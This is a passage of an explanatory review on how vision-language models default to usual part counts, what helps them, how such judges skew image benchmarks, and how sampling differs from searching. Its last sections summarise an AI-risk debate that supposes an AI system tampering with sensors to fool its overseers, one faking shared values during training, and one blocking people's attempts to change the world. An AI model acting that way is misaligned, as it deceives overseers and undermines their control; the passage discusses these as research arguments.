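The most recent closed models in the test were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, from the summer of 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on edited ones. Two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the edited pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. The problem had not disappeared by mid-2026, but Alzahrani and colleagues turned off reasoning for this comparison, so it may understate what the closed models can do.

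The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. So a vision-language model may be more likely to fail to detect a cat's missing tail than a third eye, even though a tailless cat may be easier for an image generator to draw than a three-eyed one.

The models were also much more accurate on edited pictures of buildings (82%) than on those of insects and other crawling creatures (20%). Some of this gap probably reflects ordinary difficulty with counting, since accuracy fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures did not fall in this way, which suggests that the models were recalling many of those answers instead of counting.

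### Small gains from blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues propose that models recognise the subject after a shallow look and then answer from memory. They compare this with System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. If they are right, anything that makes the subject harder to recognise, or makes the model examine the picture more closely, should reduce the error.

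Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points, as did warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts. Reasoning before answering added 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. These gains support the explanation, but they are small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and edited pictures.

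The researchers also measured the models' attention to the altered parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these parts received 35% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. The extra attention may have caused the correct answers, or it may only have been a sign of easier pictures. To test this, the researchers doubled or tripled the attention weight on the altered parts in selected components of the network. For example, if those parts had 10% of the attention in a component, tripling their weight would raise their share to 25%.

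Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. This is probably an upper estimate, since the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They also had to mark the altered parts by hand, so the method is more useful for studying the error than for fixing it in practice.

### Do worked examples help?

Vo and colleagues found that it did not help to put worked examples in the prompt before the picture to be judged. Each example was a picture, such as one of a five-legged puma, with a question and its correct answer. Some reasoning models' outputs included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

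Wang and colleagues, whose edited animals and traffic signs provided the acceptance rates discussed earlier, reached a different conclusion with up to 32 examples per prompt. Each possible answer appeared about equally often in the examples, so a model could not improve just by favouring one answer. Where possible, they also mixed normal and edited pictures. The normal pictures had passed through Gemini too, so a model could not identify the edited ones just by an artificial look.

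With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, an open model, rose by 27.2 points on edited pictures but only 2.9 on normal ones. The 27.2-point figure is uncertain, because the gains reported for the five separate tasks average only about 23 points. The smaller Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones, although it had room to improve on normal pictures, where its accuracy without examples was 86.9%. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture.

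Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 32B the same questions about animal legs but changed the content of the examples to find out what in them helped. The scores in the table cover normal and edited animals together.

| Content of the 16 examples | Correct leg counts |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% |
| Animals, with the number of legs | 54.4% |
| Flat shapes, with the number of shapes | 43.5% |
| Animals, with their colour | 34.6% |
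| Traffic signs, with their shape | 25.2% |
| Blank pictures in place of the animals | 28.4% |

Blank pictures lowered accuracy, so a longer prompt does not explain the gain. Examples with flat shapes raised the model's accuracy on legs by 11 points, even though they showed no animals. They presumably made the model more likely to count, which it could already do to some extent.

The examples with animals may also work by changing the model's prior. Suppose that a picture favours five legs over four by 100 to 1, but the prior from training favours four by 10,000 to 1. The model will answer four. If the examples make the prior equal for four and five, the model will answer five from the same picture. This would also cause some errors on normal animals, and Qwen3-VL 235B did lose 6.3 points on those. The examples may well both encourage counting and weaken the prior, but the results do not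 show how much each effect contributes.

### Blocking the parts that identify the animal

To study the mechanism, Wang and colleagues used software that assigns words to the network's encoding of each small patch of a picture. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some patches matched "peacock" and others matched "leg". When the prompt included 16 examples, all four models examined gave less attention to the "peacock" patches and more to the "leg" patches.

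They then blocked the patches that matched the animal's name, without giving any examples. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of random patches instead lowered it to 28.2%. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and random blocking again lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the shift in attention alone, because it shows that information about the animal's identity contributes to the wrong answers.

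The reverse test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave 16 examples to Qwen3-VL 32B but blocked the patches that matched the legs, its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%. So the model's improvement depended on what the picture showed, not just on guessing from the examples.

Wang and colleagues think that Vo and colleagues saw no benefit because they used too few examples with too little variety in the answers. This is plausible, since every altered bird in the earlier test had three legs and every altered mammal had five. But Wang and colleagues tested only open models, while Vo and colleagues used closed models in their main experiments. Giving both kinds of example to the same models would be a more direct way to settle the disagreement.

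### Why legs remained difficult

Examples helped the models, but leg counting remained their hardest task. On edited animals, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's leg-counting accuracy from 4.2% to 35.8%. The same number of examples raised its accuracy on animals in unusual colours from 70.0% to 96.7%. Gemma-4 31B did much better on legs, improving from 21.3% to 70.1% on edited animals, while Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points.

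The examples helped less when an edited animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. If the usual number were the only obstacle, the gains should not depend so much on the number of legs. Wang and colleagues therefore tested counting on pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number. Examples improved accuracy for some numbers but reduced it for others, such as 10 and 15.

They conclude that examples can lead a model to use a skill it already has, but do not reliably improve a weak one. Image generators have a similar distinction between hidden and missing abilities. Both problems seem to affect leg counting. The model tends to recall the usual number, and it counts less reliably when there are more legs.

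### When such a model judges an image generator

Many benchmarks use vision-language models to score generated pictures, so the scoring model may make the same assumption that the benchmark is meant to detect. None of these three studies tested models as judges of image generators, but their results suggest how the scores could be wrong.

Suppose an image generator is asked for a three-legged cat 100 times, and draws three legs in 60 pictures and four in the other 40. If the judge recognises the unusual number only half the time, as the models in CounterCount did on average, it will approve only about 30 of the 60 correct pictures. The benchmark would overstate how often the generator enforces four legs.

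The judge's error has the opposite effect when the sixth finger was not requested. If 10% of the hands drawn when ordinary hands were requested have six fingers, and the judge detects half of these, the measured violation rate is only 5%. The same kind of judge can therefore make a generator look worse at drawing variants, and better at drawing ordinary hands, than it is.

Comparisons between features can also be misleading. If a generator correctly draws 60% of unusual buildings and 60% of unusual insects, a judge with the accuracy measured for those categories would approve 49% of the buildings but only 12% of the insects. The generator would seem worse at insects, although it drew both equally well.

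The wording of the judge's question may change these results. Benchmarks often give the judge a description of what the picture should show. This could make the judge look more carefully, like the warning in CounterCount, but it could also lead the judge to approve a picture that does not match the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". Vo and colleagues did ask such questions about altered pictures, for instance whether a five-legged animal had four legs, and only 25% of the answers were correct. Either a tendency to answer "yes" or assuming the usual number would produce this error.

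The benchmarks described earlier give some reason for concern about how well judges agree with people. In CF-World, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with human raters less on explicit counterfactual pictures than it did overall. Qwen3-VL agreed with them more on those pictures, so the choice of judge matters. GPT-4o usually agreed with people in GRADE, but the questions there concerned everyday properties, so this does not show that a judge can count the legs of a five-legged dog.

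Using two models as judges is only a partial safeguard, because they can make the same mistake. Suppose each judge matches CounterCount's average rates on edited pictures, answering correctly 49.5% of the time and giving the usual number 39.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be correct about 25% of the time and both would give the usual number about 15% of the time, so more than a third of their agreements would be wrong. In practice, the share could be higher, because the same pictures may be difficult for both.

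A benchmark could measure this problem by first testing its judge on normal and altered pictures that people have checked, with separate results for each feature. Adding worked examples to the prompt might then improve the judge, but a prompt with 16 or 32 pictures can exceed 100,000 tokens (the units in which these models process text and images), which makes it slow and expensive. People would still need to check the pictures for leg counts, because even Gemma-4 31B got many edited animals wrong when given examples.

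## Does drawing good cats show that a network has the concept of a cat?

A network that draws good cats has learned what cats usually look like. Somebody who has the concept of a cat can also draw one with a part changed, and can tell a cat from a strange object that shares some of its features. Whether good pictures are evidence of these further abilities matters in a dispute about AI safety, where part of the argument is about computer-generated faces.

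Keeping the usual features is not in itself a sign that a network lacks the concept, because people keep them too.

### Inventing animals for another planet

In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward reported that adults who invented animals for a distant planet mostly gave them eyes, legs and two matching sides, even when he asked them to use their wildest imagination. He called this tendency structured imagination.

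In a later experiment, 71 students drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth. Ninety-nine percent of the drawings had at least one standard sense organ (such as an eye), 97% had at least one arm, leg, wing or fin, and 91% had two matching sides. When asked what had influenced them, 63% of the students named a particular Earth animal. These were mostly the animals that another group listed first and most often when asked for examples. Humans were an exception, influencing 12 drawings although only one person in the other group had listed them.

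Nobody asked these students to leave out eyes or legs, so the drawings show a strong default rather than enforcement. A companion experiment came closer to testing enforcement. It asked 135 students to invent tools for intelligent aliens, and told 69 of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or other limbs. These 69 relied on familiar tools about as often as the others (72% against 64%), but only 23% of them drew a handle, against 73% of the others. Many added a mouthpiece or a harness instead. They started from something like a hammer and changed the part that the alien could not use, although the instructions did not mention handles.

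The implicit prompts in CF-World are the nearest equivalent for image models, and every model scored lower on them than on ordinary scenes. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but both require working out which usual feature has to change.

*A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp, 2013) proposes that people invent new members of a category by sampling from a probability distribution over its members, which is also how image models are usually described. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* (Dennis and Little, 2017) objects that experiments on structured imagination themselves bring familiar examples to mind, and uses abstract shapes to reduce this effect. The objection is reasonable, because someone asked for an "animal" may take this as a request for eyes and legs. The percentages above therefore probably overstate how limited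 people's imagination is.

### A man with two heads

Karmiloff-Smith (1990), in *Constraints on representational change*, asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist. She did the same with a man and an animal. Children aged 4 to 6 left parts out or changed their size and shape. Those aged 8 to 10 moved or turned parts and added some from other kinds of thing, such as wings on a house. She proposed that a young child knows how to draw a house as a list of steps in a fixed order, while an older child knows it as a set of features that can be rearranged.

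Later studies found young children more flexible than this, especially when the request was specific. Spensley and Taylor (1999) report in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* that young children could change a drawing partway through, for example when drawing a man with a beard. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) tested children aged 3 to 9 in *Constraints on Representational Change: Drawing a Man with Two Heads* and also found more flexibility than earlier work had claimed. But many of the younger ones were still inflexible, and misunderstanding the task could not easily explain this.

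Young children who failed to draw a two-headed man tended to draw two complete men. Some image models made a similar mistake with clocks, printing the requested time in the date window and leaving the hands at 10:10. In both cases the request changed the picture, but the parts kept their usual arrangement.

In *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*, Picard and Vinter (2007) asked 240 children aged 5 to 9 to draw things such as a house with wings and a house transformed into a boot. Some children drew from imagination, and others from clay models, photographs or line drawings. Their drawings improved as they became better at interrupting their drawing routine early, but not because they became better at changing the order of the parts. This is a little like sketch-rnn, whose earlier strokes strongly influence the later ones.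 Difficulty with the pencil does not seem to be the main obstacle. When Picard and Vinter let children erase parts of a finished drawing in an earlier study, the young ones' deletions were no more sophisticated than when they drew.

In a five-month study of 315 children aged 6 to 9, researchers showed them various pretend people. The children's drawings became more inventive straight afterwards, but the younger children later went back to drawing their usual figures.

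Skill at drawing typical examples of a concept can develop separately from skill at altering them. A child can put wings on a house while still drawing both very crudely, and an image model can produce a photorealistic dog but fail to give it a fifth leg. A polished picture of a cat is therefore weak evidence that a network can alter a cat's usual features. No study here gave children and image models the same requests, so we can't say that a five-year-old does better than a particular model.

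### Sampling a cat and searching for the best one

Another way to examine a network's concept of a cat is to ask for the picture that it rates most highly as a cat. This is a job for a classifier, a network that takes a picture and gives a rating for each possible label. Let f(x) be the rating that picture x gets for "cat". Activation maximisation starts from noise or an ordinary picture and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises this rating fastest:

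x ← x + η ∇f(x)

The number η sets the step size. A diffusion model also changes pixels step by step, but its score function points towards more probable pictures, whereas activation maximisation moves towards pictures with a higher rating, whether or not anything like them ever occurs.

The results often look nothing like the pictures a generator produces. The search can repeat a part many times or produce a pattern that people can't recognise. Researchers call an unrecognisable picture a fooling image if the classifier labels it with high confidence.

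A simplified classifier can explain repeated parts. Suppose each visible cat's eye multiplies the odds of "cat" by 10. This works well on photographs, where cats show one or two eyes. But a picture with ten eyes gets odds ten billion times higher than a picture with none, and if training contained no such picture, the classifier never learned to rate it lower. The classifier could therefore prefer ten eyes even if a generator trained on the same photographs learned to draw two.

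Even a classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities can give a bizarre picture a higher "cat" probability than an ordinary cat picture. Imagine that half of all pictures show cats, and that some strange pattern makes up one in a billion cat pictures and one in a trillion of the others. The probability of "cat" is then 99.9% for a picture with this pattern. If an ordinary cat picture gets only 90%, because some other animals look much the same, a search for the highest "cat" probability will choose the pattern over the ordinary picture. A generator that samples cat pictures at their true frequencies would produce the pattern once in a billion attempts.

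Guidance, which samples roughly in proportion to p(x) p(c|x)^w, lies between the two procedures. In the invented example, w would have to be about 200 for the strange pattern to be as likely as an ordinary cat, far above the usual value of around 7.5. The factor p(x) keeps the pictures ordinary, so it can also suppress a legitimate three-eyed cat.

### Pushing a generator towards a reward

Tuning an image generator on human preferences introduces this kind of search, with the reward model in place of the classifier. The penalty's strength, β, limits how far the search can go.

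Suppose that one picture in a million has a flaw for which the reward model wrongly adds 10 points. With a penalty of β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the flaw by about 22,000, so it appears in 2% of pictures and testers might barely notice it. With the penalty halved to β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the original odds by about 485 million, and the flaw appears in 99.8% of pictures. This is over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

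In the experiments described earlier, image models tuned to a reward lost diversity. That is part of this pattern, but the experiments do not show that the pictures stopped looking like their subjects. Jiang and colleagues got more visible damage, a blurry octopus, from a very strong guidance term, although they used no reward model.

### Faces that keep their noses

The difference between sampling and searching is central to an argument about whether AI systems could learn human values. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, discusses it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). The basic case for existential risk ("x-risk") is that highly capable AI systems will probably pursue goals that are disastrous for people.

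Part of that case is the claim that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description omitted people's desire to avoid boredom, for example, the best future according to it might be one pleasant moment repeated for ever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She points to This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and includes eight that she did not select for quality. Hardly any of the site's faces have a strange structure, let alone a missing nose, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. In her view, an adult who writes down human values from memory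 and leaves out boredom makes the same kind of error as a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

The argument does not require perfect learning. People also differ in their values and learn them partly from examples, so Grace thinks some difference between a person's values and an AI system's may be harmless. She expects the difference to shrink with more data. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share people's values during training, because its real goals could be almost anything.

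Generated faces support her claim that a network can learn a complicated concept without dropping a main component. Eight portraits alone are little evidence, since eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, but she also relies on having seen many others. The example is weaker because portraits are an unusually easy subject, with the eyes and nose in much the same place in each one. Networks trained on hands or clothes make more obvious mistakes, such as sixth fingers and third trouser legs.

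### What happens under a search

Seven weeks later, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her point by point. They agree that some errors in learned values are harmless. Let U(s) be how good an outcome s really is and U′(s) the learned estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the best outcome and b is the one that the estimate ranks highest, then

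U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

Choosing b therefore loses at most 2ε, which is small if ε is small.

But this holds only if the estimate is close for every possible outcome. Jenner and Treutlein expect the estimate to be nearly perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others. Their main example is an AI system that tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to the people in charge. If people judge outcomes by what the sensors show, training will teach the system to rate this outcome highly. A system that searches for the highest-rated outcome may then find it, even if it would otherwise be rare.

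Jenner and Treutlein argue that the generated faces do not resolve this concern, because they show only that a network can sample from a distribution for which it has many examples. There are no examples of achievements beyond human ability. The obvious way to produce them is to search for whatever a learned judge rates most highly, but current judges fail under such a search. For example, when the judge is a face discriminator, the picture it rates as most face-like is not a face.

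Some readers who sided with Grace answered that nobody generates faces by maximising a discriminator's rating. One of them pointed out that StyleGAN2-ADA, an adversarial network for faces, draws a normal face when every number in its latent vector is zero, the most probable value. This shows that searching for a typical face is safe, but searching for a highly rated face is a different task, just as finding the most probable essay is different from finding the best one.

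A better defence is that a system can combine both, as guided diffusion models do, and search for highly rated plans only among fairly typical ones. The penalty β in reward tuning works similarly. The drawback is that results stay close to what has been done before. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. This seems plausible and could be tested, but the critic reported no experiment.

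Another difference is that people recognise a badly drawn face at once, but a bad plan can look excellent to them, so labels for faces are much more reliable than labels for good outcomes. Jenner and Treutlein add that a system might understand what people want and still not act on it, because training has directed it towards something else. A mild parallel in image models is that the small diffusion models could already draw small blue circles but did not do so when asked plainly.

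The reply is stronger when an AI system has to search for results far better than any in its training data, while Grace's argument is stronger for systems that mostly imitate. Grace's argument also counts against the idea that learned concepts tend to lose whole components.

The three-eyed cat suggests that a network may keep every component of a concept and also keep features that were merely common. Neither side takes this possibility from image models. Grace briefly considers a version of the problem for values, in which an AI system infers from how rarely people change things that they want the world to stay as it is, and blocks attempts to improve it. A portrait site cannot reveal such an error, because nobody asks it for an unusual face.
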